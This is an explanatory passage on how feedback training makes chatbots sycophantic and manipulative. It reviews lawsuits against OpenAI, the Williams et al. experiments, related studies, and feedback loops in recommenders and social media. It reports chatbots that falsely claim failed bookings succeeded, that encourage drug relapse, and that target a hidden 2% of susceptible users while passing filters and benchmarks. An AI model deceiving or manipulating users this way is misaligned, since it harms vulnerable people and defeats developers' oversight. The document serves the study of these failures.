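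In February 2026, a judge granted a request to coordinate 12 other suits filed in California. In their petition, published with the order as Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that made people psychologically dependent on it. They list "heightened sycophancy", stored personal details and human-like displays of empathy among those design choices. OpenAI supported coordination, and the judge decided only that the cases were complex and suitable for it. By July there were about two dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The litigation could last for years.

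More cases followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another case, in which parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Bad medical advice can result from gaps in a model's knowledge as well as from sycophancy, so a rise in lawsuits is not in itself evidence of it.

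On 14 October, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, after Florida sued in June. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They want courts to order changes to the product and impose penalties. OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports OpenAI's figure that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but we can learn little about the heaviest users from an average.

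OpenAI says that in April 2025 it misread its users' approval and did not intend the flattery. The states go well beyond that account by alleging deliberate design. The employees' reports could matter to that dispute because they suggest that some staff recognised the problem before HH reached the public.

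## How a model can learn to manipulate its most susceptible users

Users reported the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update within days, partly because so many of them had encountered it. A model that behaved badly with only a few users would be much harder to catch. Williams and colleagues produced such models in simulation just by training them to get good ratings.

They call it feedback gaming when a model earns a high reward by influencing or deceiving the person who gives the feedback. Unlike Composer's needless questions, which exploited a gap in a formula, feedback gaming exploits gaps in people's knowledge or weaknesses in their judgement. "Manipulate" here describes the effect of the model's replies, since training can produce such replies without the model planning to deceive anyone.

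### Training on simulated users

The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and almost always behaved well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for Llama to reply to. A second model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

In a typical round, the researchers collected 160 conversations. They treated the ten with the best ratings as thumbs-up and the ten with the worst as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely. KTO suits thumbs ratings because it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations, and the researchers repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

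The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble. The ratings below are averages from users who all gave exploitable feedback.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as going back to drugs | To encourage it and leave out the consequences | 4.30 | 8.61 |
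| Bookings | Good news, since they could not see that the booking had failed | To claim success or steer them away from booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on risky actions | The good mood they were in after taking the risk | To play down the risk so that they would take it | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In one booking conversation, a user wants a restaurant table for an anniversary. The trained chatbot calls the reservation tool, which returns an error and an instruction not to give false information. The chatbot then tells the user that it has "successfully booked a table".

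Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the booking error, so training favoured any reply that left it out. The chatbot sometimes claimed the booking had succeeded, questioned whether the user really wanted to go, or asked for more details as if it had not yet tried to book. Users did not have to be unusually gullible for this to work, because none of them could see the error.

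The habit also spread between some settings, but not all. A chatbot trained only to advise on risky actions consistently claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and its average rating for bookings was 7.68. Training on politics didn't have this effect.

Replacing the user with a reward model doesn't solve the problem if the reward model also lacks information about what happened. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) describes a role-playing experiment in which an agent takes a hidden action, and a user who sees only the consequence asks for an explanation. A reward model scores the answer for helpfulness and safety, and answers that conceal the agent's responsibility can score well.

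### Recognising the 2%

Any user can miss an error message that a chatbot hides, but few would approve of a chatbot that encouraged them to relapse. So for therapy-style conversations, the researchers mixed two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful validation, while the others preferred replies that were kind but honest. The chatbot also received notes about each user, similar to the stored memory of a commercial assistant. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

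Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave well with everyone else. In one test, a restaurant owner called Mateo asks for help with his temper after shouting at his sous chef and snapping at his wife. The test has two versions, which differ only in one part of his profile. When the profile describes him as receptive to feedback, the chatbot praises him for recognising the harm and suggests exploring its causes. When the profile says that he believes the chatbot's advice is infallible, the chatbot tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should yell at them more often.

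The ratings show why training favours this. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Chatbot | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users | Average if 2% are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

A chatbot that encouraged everyone would get terrible ratings from the 98% of users who aren't gameable, but one that treats the two groups differently can please both. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users got lower ratings from them than the one trained only on gameable users, so it probably exploited them less fully. Its ratings from them were still much higher than before training.

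Almost none of this shows up in the average rating. If the chatbot had improved with ordinary users but still earned 4.30 from gameable ones, its average would have been 7.08, so targeting added only about 0.04 points to the average. A developer who watched average satisfaction would see a slightly better product, and an A/B test would support releasing it. Reading a few conversations might also miss the problem. If the chatbot misbehaved with every gameable user and nobody else, someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong.

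### How clear the clues must be

Targeting depends on how well the chatbot can tell users apart. Going by the first two rows of the table, harmful validation gains 4.31 points with a gameable user and loses 5.37 with anyone else. If *q* is the probability that a user is gameable, it pays only when

$$4.31\,q > 5.37\,(1 - q)$$

or when *q* is above about 55%. If only 2% of users are gameable, a clue must be about 60 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability that far. Notes that describe someone as gullible can easily be that informative.

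Williams and colleagues also tried other clues. In one experiment, the notes on gameable users mentioned red things, the notes on other users mentioned blue things, and nothing else differed. The chatbot learned to target gameable users even faster, perhaps because describing someone as gullible had made it more careful at first. In harder versions, it had no notes and relied on subtle differences in the opening message, or on the user's next reply when the openings were identical. It then behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

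But half the users in these follow-up experiments were gameable, so by the same calculation a clue needs to be only about 1.25 times as common among gameable users as among the others. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can target a tiny minority using clear clues or a large group using faint ones, but not whether it could target a tiny minority using faint ones. A commercial assistant might not have to rely on faint clues, because months of stored conversations can reveal a lot about a person.

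Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model receives a particular cue. Backdoors usually come from an attacker who tampers with the training data, but here the behaviour came from ordinary ratings. In an earlier version of the paper, they suggest that people could accidentally train a model to behave harmfully only with users who share their profile.

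### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing in examples from publicly available safety datasets. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm.

The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a simple instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5 with a cut-off at 2. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the more promising ones did not add up when they were combined.

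In the booking setting, filtering mainly changed the form of the deception. One user was considering a weekend pass for a film festival but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. When the ticket system returned an error, the original chatbot mentioned a technical problem and offered to try again. After training on ratings alone, the chatbot claimed to have found the information and quoted a $50 price. After training with the filter, it agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. This is reasonable advice on its own, so a judge could easily let it pass, but the user never learns that the ticket system failed.

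In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll compared removing manipulative behavior to playing whack-a-mole. Removing one form leaves the incentive in place, so another may appear, and it may be harder to detect.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. With bookings and risky advice, the judge missed much of the bad behaviour, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's replies and that hiding errors from them was deceptive. With therapy-style talk and politics, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway.

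The chatbot trained with the filter seems to have learned from borderline cases. If users always give the highest rating to the most validating of the acceptable replies, training makes validation more likely in general, including validation that the judge would have rejected. For example, when a truck driver wondered whether he needed to smoke to stay alert on night drives, the chatbot agreed that he did and said it wasn't there to change his habits. A developer who removes every clearly harmful example can therefore still train a harmful model.

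After the talk, someone asked Carroll whether a model could identify susceptible users so that developers could leave them out of training. He thought this might be possible because the chatbot sometimes named the traits that made users vulnerable in its written reasoning. The team had not tested the idea. Excluding these users could remove the reward for exploiting them, but it wouldn't help with failed bookings, where any user can be deceived.

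### Tests that missed the change

Williams and colleagues also ran three standard tests on the trained chatbots. The first measures how much the model's accuracy changes when a user suggests an answer. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of work depends on what the user says about it. The third measures the probability that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

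| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-style talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-style talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-style talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Scores on two of the tests changed when the chatbot had learned to validate everyone. When it had learned to target 2% of users, its scores were slightly better than before training. The booking chatbot had the same scores as the original. The chatbot with added safety data scored best, although the data had barely reduced its harmful behaviour. A developer who relied on these tests would therefore have been most reassured by a model that was still harmful.

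These tests contain nothing to suggest that a user is susceptible to manipulation, so they don't trigger the targeted behaviour. Tests with realistic user profiles might trigger it, but the developer is in the best position to run them because outsiders don't know which profiles appeared in the training data.

Reading the model's reasoning is another possible check. The researchers asked a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. When talking to a man tempted to return to methamphetamine, it planned to validate his beliefs and "avoid mentioning the negative consequences of his addiction". It usually presented such plans as for the user's own good, even though its training had not used a scratchpad. This is weak evidence about the model's motives, because the researchers repeatedly instructed it to explain them, and written reasoning may not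 reflect how a model reaches its answer. Using a scratchpad could also change the chatbot's behaviour. In the booking setting, it stopped inventing information but still did not mention the error.

### Whether the results apply to real products

All the feedback on these conversations was simulated. The researchers reply that it only needs to resemble the feedback of a small minority of users, since the chatbot can learn to target them. This is a good reply if the clues to who is susceptible are clear enough, and the Claude data suggest that some real users reward harmful conversations. But the simulation rated every conversation and selected from those ratings, whereas real users rate very few. Whether susceptible users would provide enough examples depends on how often they rate their conversations.

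Some of the settings are artificial, such as those in which the booking tool always fails or people who take a risk always enjoy it. The researchers acknowledge this and say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, so the experiments don't measure how common it is in commercial products. They add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. But these platforms are also companion apps, which may attract more vulnerable people, and a handful of cases is too few to tell whether the training or the mix of users explains the harm.

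Testing the idea on real users would raise ethical problems because it would deliberately expose vulnerable people to harmful advice. The researchers instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their evaluators. The evaluators judged factual answers and code, so the study supports the claim that models can learn to deceive human raters, but not that they would learn to identify vulnerable ones.

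A simulation also can't show how well manipulation works on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately tests a model's tendency to use manipulative tactics and the success of those tactics, in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. The Llama experiments mostly concern the model's tendency to manipulate. They show that training can make a chatbot encourage a relapse, but not how many people would follow its advice.

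Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the effect is not limited to models as small as Llama-3-8B. Williams and colleagues expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Their own attempts to train over conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two turns.

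### Larger models and a different training method

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) examined whether larger models are safer by training 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three of the same settings. Half of the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more each model encouraged harm (or, in the political setting, agreed with the user) with gameable users than with other users.

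Larger models did less harmful targeting in therapy-style talk, where its correlation with model size was −0.84. They did more of it in the other settings, with correlations of 0.81 for advice on risky actions and 0.72 for politics.

To find out why, the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Larger models became safer than smaller ones, as they had been in therapy-style talk, only when the researchers also gave the chatbot notes saying which users were vulnerable and removed the differences in style between users' messages. Until then, gameable users had written in a way that sought validation. Larger models seem better both at heeding explicit warnings and at picking up hints about what a user wants to hear.

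This combination is worrying for a general-purpose assistant, which usually isn't instructed to act as a therapist and isn't told which users are vulnerable. But the models are no newer than Llama 3 and far smaller than the leading assistants, so the study doesn't show how today's strongest models would behave.

Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, which compares five replies to the same prompt. With this method, a model can learn to give harmful replies only if it already gives them fairly often. Picking the ten best conversations from 160, by contrast, gives a rare harmful reply a better chance of entering the training data. In therapy-style conversations, many of the models with safety training resisted the pressure to become harmful, while two medium-sized models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots. Imperfect ratings create an incentive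 to exploit people, but whether a model learns to do so also depends on its earlier safety training and on how the developer uses the ratings.

Most of the seven safety benchmarks the researchers checked were poor predictors of which models would go wrong. A sycophancy benchmark helped predict this in the advice setting, but not in therapy-style talk. Three of the models initially showed no difference in how they treated the two groups in therapy-style talk, but one of them ended up worse than much smaller models.

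### Training to win over an audience

A model can also learn to mislead when it addresses an audience rather than one susceptible user. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. In each comparison, 20 simulated people with different life stories chose between two messages. The model learned from the message most of them preferred and, in one version of the training, also learned to predict their comments. The title refers to a model competing more successfully but behaving less as intended.

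Trained models beat their original versions more than half the time, and in most cases misleading content also became more common. The figures below are from the version that learned from comments.

| Task and model | Wins against original | Misleading content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented products | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
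| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract describes the first result as a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Among the 1,024 products tested, misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, a smaller difference than the variation between repeated gradings of the same pitches. The abstract also pairs some of the gains with increases in misleading content from a different model or training method. The result for Qwen on social media is much stronger, where misleading posts rose from about 17 to 49, but Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

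The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, sex, education and income instead of life stories, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

Unlike the chatbot experiments, this one included a test with real people. They preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which is close to its success rate with the simulated audience. Training on simulated customers can therefore make a model more persuasive to real ones, but deception may not be the reason, since few of the pitches were misleading.

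In one misleading pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A shopper comparing two pitches can't check this. El and Zou suggest that real users might notice such made-up claims and penalise them, which could reduce the problem. But the feedback would have to come from people who had received the watch case, not from people deciding which one to buy.

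## How repeated retraining changes both the system and its users

The simulated users in these experiments judged the last round of conversations by the same standards as the first. Real users may come to expect whatever a system has been giving them, so each version can influence the feedback that trains the next. A single round of training, or an A/B test lasting a few weeks, shows people's immediate response to a change but not what they will want after a year of it, or which of them will still be using the product.

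### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank judges a loan applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The bank's records then seem to confirm its judgement. Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining, and the researchers worked out the conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable model.

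An invented example shows the main possibilities. Suppose users want an amount 1 of something, such as praise, plus *e* times the amount the system last gave them. Each retraining matches the system to current demand. If $x_t$ is the amount the system gives after *t* retrainings, then

$$x_{t+1} = 1 + e\,x_t$$

Starting from 0 with *e* = 0.5, the system gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and settles at 2, which is 1/(1 − *e*) and twice what users would have wanted without the system's influence. With *e* = 0.9, the value would settle at 10, and with *e* at 1 or above, it would grow without limit. If people tire of what they get, *e* is negative. At −1, the system alternates between 1 and 0 forever, because each version corrects for the one before.

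At 2, the system gives users exactly what they now want, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem. A developer who saw demand rise from 1 to 1.5 after the first release could easily conclude that the release had been too cautious.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Retraining is sure to settle if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The number γ describes how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change. If the error in the praise example is the squared gap between supply and demand, γ/β is 1, which is why *e* has to lie between −1 and 1.

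Smaller updates solve only part of the problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later work, describes a form of retraining that discourages large jumps between versions. Suppose the developer in the example moves only halfway towards current demand each time. With *e* at −1, the system settles at 0.5 instead of alternating. With *e* above 1, it still grows without limit, but more slowly.

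Retraining can also settle on a bad model. It stops changing a model once that model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might do better on the data it would produce itself. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the worst possible model when each model is judged on the data it would produce.

The praise example, like the theory behind it, assumes that a given version always produces the same demand, whatever came before. But people who have spent a year with a flattering assistant may keep their new tastes even if the developer restores an old version. The example also treats users as one average person who never leaves and isn't influenced by friends, news or rival products. It doesn't show that 2 is worse than 1, and some acquired tastes are good, such as a programmer's growing insistence on well-tested code. Finally,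 *e* is hard to measure because supply and demand rise together. To find out which is driving the other, a developer would have to keep some users on an unchanged version for a long time.

### The incentive to change users

In the praise example, users change as a side effect of the system's attempts to match their demand, but some systems can do better by changing their users. A version of one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with invented numbers, shows how. A news site has two equally large groups of readers. Left alone, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would click on a political story. The site uses a model's predictions to decide what to show, which reinforces readers' habits. Each point a prediction is above 50% raises the group's click rate by 0.3 points, and each point below lowers it by the same amount, so a prediction of 60% for the first group would raise its rate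 to 63%.

Repeated retraining settles on a prediction that about 64% of the first group will click, and about 64% do. But the model with the lowest average error for individual readers would predict 75%, and about 68% would click. Its prediction for the group would be wrong, but its average error would still be lower because readers are easier to predict when their behaviour is more one-sided.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, examined when a system will improve its performance by changing its users. They point out that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by learning about its users or by changing them. Similarly, a system trained on human feedback can earn better ratings by making people easier to satisfy.

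A system that learns only from immediate reactions should not learn to pursue later benefits. Researchers tested this with a simple game in which one option always gave half a point more immediately but took away a full point in the next round. Under most ordinary training methods, the system chose the immediate gain. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large groups of copies, the system often learned to give up the immediate gain, although each copy was still learning only from its current reward. One ordinary method also produced this behavior in three of five runs, so rewarding only immediate results does not always prevent a system from learning to pursue later ones.

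The researchers also built a toy news site. Seeing a story always increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top story visited less often. Within a few hundred steps, the readership usually consisted of a single type of reader. Selecting among copies made predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and changed readers' interests more. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, selection caused more change only above 60%, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the way stories changed readers' interests. Because the researchers built the changes in readers into the simulation, it doesn't measure how quickly real readers change.

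A company can create a similar incentive without such an algorithm. If it tests several versions on users and releases the one that brings back the most users, it is selecting for lasting effects on them, even if it trained every version on immediate reactions alone. OpenAI chose its April 2025 update partly this way. Choosing once among a handful of versions is much weaker selection than making thousands of automated choices, but companies repeat it with every release.

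*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommenders that look ahead with ones that don't. The simulated users gradually adopted whatever tastes would be easiest to satisfy, given what they expected to see. Users with some tastes also chose less randomly, which let the recommender get more reward from them. The researchers scored users' choices against their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

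| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead scored highest on the usual measure, engagement under users' current tastes. But users' choices had slightly negative value when judged by the tastes they started with. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but not as far.

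The penalty largely prevented this, though the comparison favours it because the penalised recommender was trained to improve the measures in the last two columns. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would accept. They also deliberately chose a setting where changing people's tastes would benefit the recommender, and acknowledge that real settings may differ.

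### When dissatisfied users leave

Feedback can also shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60% of an assistant's users prefer candour and 40% prefer flattery, and the assistant flatters. Each month, 10% of those who prefer candour leave, but only 2% of those who prefer flattery do. If nobody new joins, about 65% of the remaining users prefer flattery after a year.

Average satisfaction rises throughout the year although the assistant stays the same. A developer who retrained on the ratings would conclude that flattery had become popular and might add more of it, driving away more of the users who prefer candour. In this example, the developer would notice that half the users had left. A growing product might attract enough new users to hide the losses. If its reputation mainly attracted people who wanted flattery, the new users would skew the ratings further.

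### Twitter's engagement ranking

Evidence about real users comes mostly from social media, where companies have long ranked posts by predicted engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023. For each of 806 users, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

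The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied.

| What users reported | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
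| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. So the ranking held their attention with political tweets they said they would rather not see. Kleinberg and colleagues described this conflict between impulsive and considered preferences.

When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because fewer tweets came from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents remained about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a ranking with more material might avoid this problem. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which giving less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly reduced exposure to toxic content without making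 the platform less enjoyable.

The audit compared the two feeds at one moment, after Twitter's ranking had spent years influencing whom people followed and what they wrote. The ranking had therefore influenced the chronological feed too, and the audit may understate the ranking's long-term effect on what people see. The audit also didn't measure whether the small changes in feeling lasted beyond the survey.

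### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Facebook's experience shows how a ranking system can change the content it later ranks. In January 2018 the company began to favour posts that provoked "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents in which a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30. The company adjusted these values for how closely the people were connected.

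Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being. Internal documents show that the company was also concerned that users were commenting and sharing less. By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. People spent less time on Facebook, as it had expected, but comments declined more slowly and more people used it daily. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful.

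But an angry comment counted as much as a kind one. BuzzFeed, an online publisher, had a hit with "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of them counted as significant, they had the same weight as 480,000 likes, before any adjustment. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

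Political parties also adapted. In a 2019 report, Facebook's researchers described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents earned the most engagement. Users who had never responded to angry posts could now see more of them, because other people's responses had changed what parties wrote.

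Facebook also had trouble reversing the effect because it judged proposed fixes by the measure that had caused it. In the spring of 2020, it reduced a ranking factor that favoured posts likely to spread through long chains of sharing, but only for civic and health information. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. When staff proposed a wider change, Zuckerberg would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score, according to an internal memo.

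These documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed, but weaker evidence of how much the ranking changed politics. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining, and the parties may have preferred to blame Facebook for their own choices. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former employee warns that outsiders can easily misread the company's internal posts. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media.

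### Experiments that found no change in attitudes

Large experiments have found that changing a feed affects what people see much more than it affects their opinions. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). These users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge, their views on issues and their dislike of the other side did not change significantly.

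A related experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to a summary by Scimex, a science news site, this reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and political news by more than half. It also left people knowing less about the news but had no significant effect on polarization.

These results are evidence against the idea that a ranking quickly changes what its users believe, but it might still do so over years, or by changing what everybody posts. The participants' friends, political parties and newspapers were still writing for the usual ranking, so the experiments could not detect the kind of change that Facebook's researchers reported in Poland.

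Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, looked for this wider effect in survey data from Italy and the United States. After Facebook's 2018 change, people who got political information online, particularly from Facebook, became more extreme and more hostile to opponents relative to people who did not. The effect on extremism may have taken time to appear. The data are observational, so something else that affected the two groups differently around 2018 could explain part of the result.

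Their explanation is that people with extreme views are more willing to like and share. Suppose 100 people click on a moderate article and two share it, while 60 click on an extreme one and 15 share it. If the platform counts a share as one extra click, the moderate article leads by 102 points to 75. If a share counts as five clicks, the extreme article leads by 135 to 110. The platform then ranks the extreme article higher, so more people click on it and it gains more points. A similar risk arises when a chatbot's developer trains on ratings from the few users who give them.

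### From feeds to chatbots

Facebook's ranking changed what people wrote because publishers competed to rank highly. A chatbot has no such publishers, but it writes its own answers, and retraining can change them directly. The audit and the documents therefore show that feedback can push a system away from what people say they want, but not how large the effect would be in a chatbot.

A chatbot could also pass its mistakes on to the people who are supposed to correct it. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a false news story makes it seem more accurate. If reading a chatbot's error has the same effect, some users will later approve of answers that repeat the error, and training on their approval will reinforce it.

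Such a loop is hard to see from the outside. Sharma and colleagues, for example, could not explain the rise of disempowerment potential in Claude's feedback data. A developer could isolate changes in the model by giving an old and a new version identical prompts in fresh conversations. Differences between their answers would come from training or from a change in the standing instructions. Measuring the effects on users would require comparing people who had used each version for months.

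### Memory and long conversations

An assistant can also adapt to one person without retraining, through its stored notes and the conversation so far. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared answers to the same questions with and without each of several kinds of text, including a user's profile. Placing the profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points.

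| Text before the question | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long conversation about maths and science | −1.5 |
| Long personal conversation, without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| User's profile, then the long maths and science conversation | +2.4 |
| User's profile, then a long personal conversation | +3.5 |

Length alone therefore did not cause the increase in agreement. Personal conversation increased agreement even when it came from someone other than the user, so the model may have picked up a sociable tone as well as facts about the user. A profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. A memory system that inserts its notes just before each question could therefore cause more sycophancy than one that puts them earlier in the conversation.

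The user's attitude made a larger difference than any of these texts. Without any profile or earlier conversation, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the question suggested the user was closed to disagreement, and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Users who resist disagreement may therefore be the least likely to get a second opinion, even though they may need it most.

The researchers wrote every conversation in advance, so no user could respond to what the model said. They also cite a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues that found more sycophantic agreement when models had access to earlier interactions or a memory profile. Together, these results make it likely that personal context increases sycophancy, though by very different amounts in different models.

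Stored memory can also create a feedback loop. If an assistant notes that someone likes encouragement, encourages them, and records their pleased reaction, each conversation makes encouragement more likely in the next. The loop affects only that person. Deleting the notes stops them from influencing the assistant, but it would not undo any change in what the person believes or expects.

### Delusional spirals

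The most serious reported cases are delusional spirals, in which a user's false belief grows over days or weeks of conversation while the chatbot keeps affirming it. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes several, drawing on press accounts. In one, a speculative late-night chat grew into a story that took over the user's life. The user slept and ate badly, reported growing stress and asked the assistant for sanity checks, but it continued the story. Other families described users who relied more and more on the chatbot, withdrew from other people and became increasingly grandiose. Some cases ended in involuntary hospitalisation or jail.

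Something like the praise equation could apply from one message to the next. Suppose the assistant endorses an idea as strongly as the user seems to believe it, and the user's confidence then rises with the endorsement. The belief levels off if each increase in endorsement produces a smaller increase in confidence, but keeps growing if it produces a larger one. Tests of a single reply would miss this growth, because a small amount of encouragement can look harmless.

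Anderson and colleagues attribute spirals partly to training that rewards each reply for being agreeable and keeping the conversation going. That is plausible, and would explain why an assistant continues when it should slow down. But press reports focus on the worst outcomes and don't compare users with similar people who didn't use a chatbot. They can't show how often spirals happen, or how much of the harm came from the model's training, its memory, the conversation itself or an illness that had already begun.

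A spiral can affect later training, even though it can happen without any change to the model's weights. In the Claude data, people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations above average. If a developer rewards those conversations, the assistant becomes more likely to respond to everyone else the way it responded to a deluded user.

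## How hostile users can corrupt a system that learns from them

Some users rate answers, or choose what to type, to change what the system tells everyone else. The developer receives the same thumbs-up from them as from people who sincerely approve of an assistant for confirming their delusions, and an update based on that feedback reaches every user.

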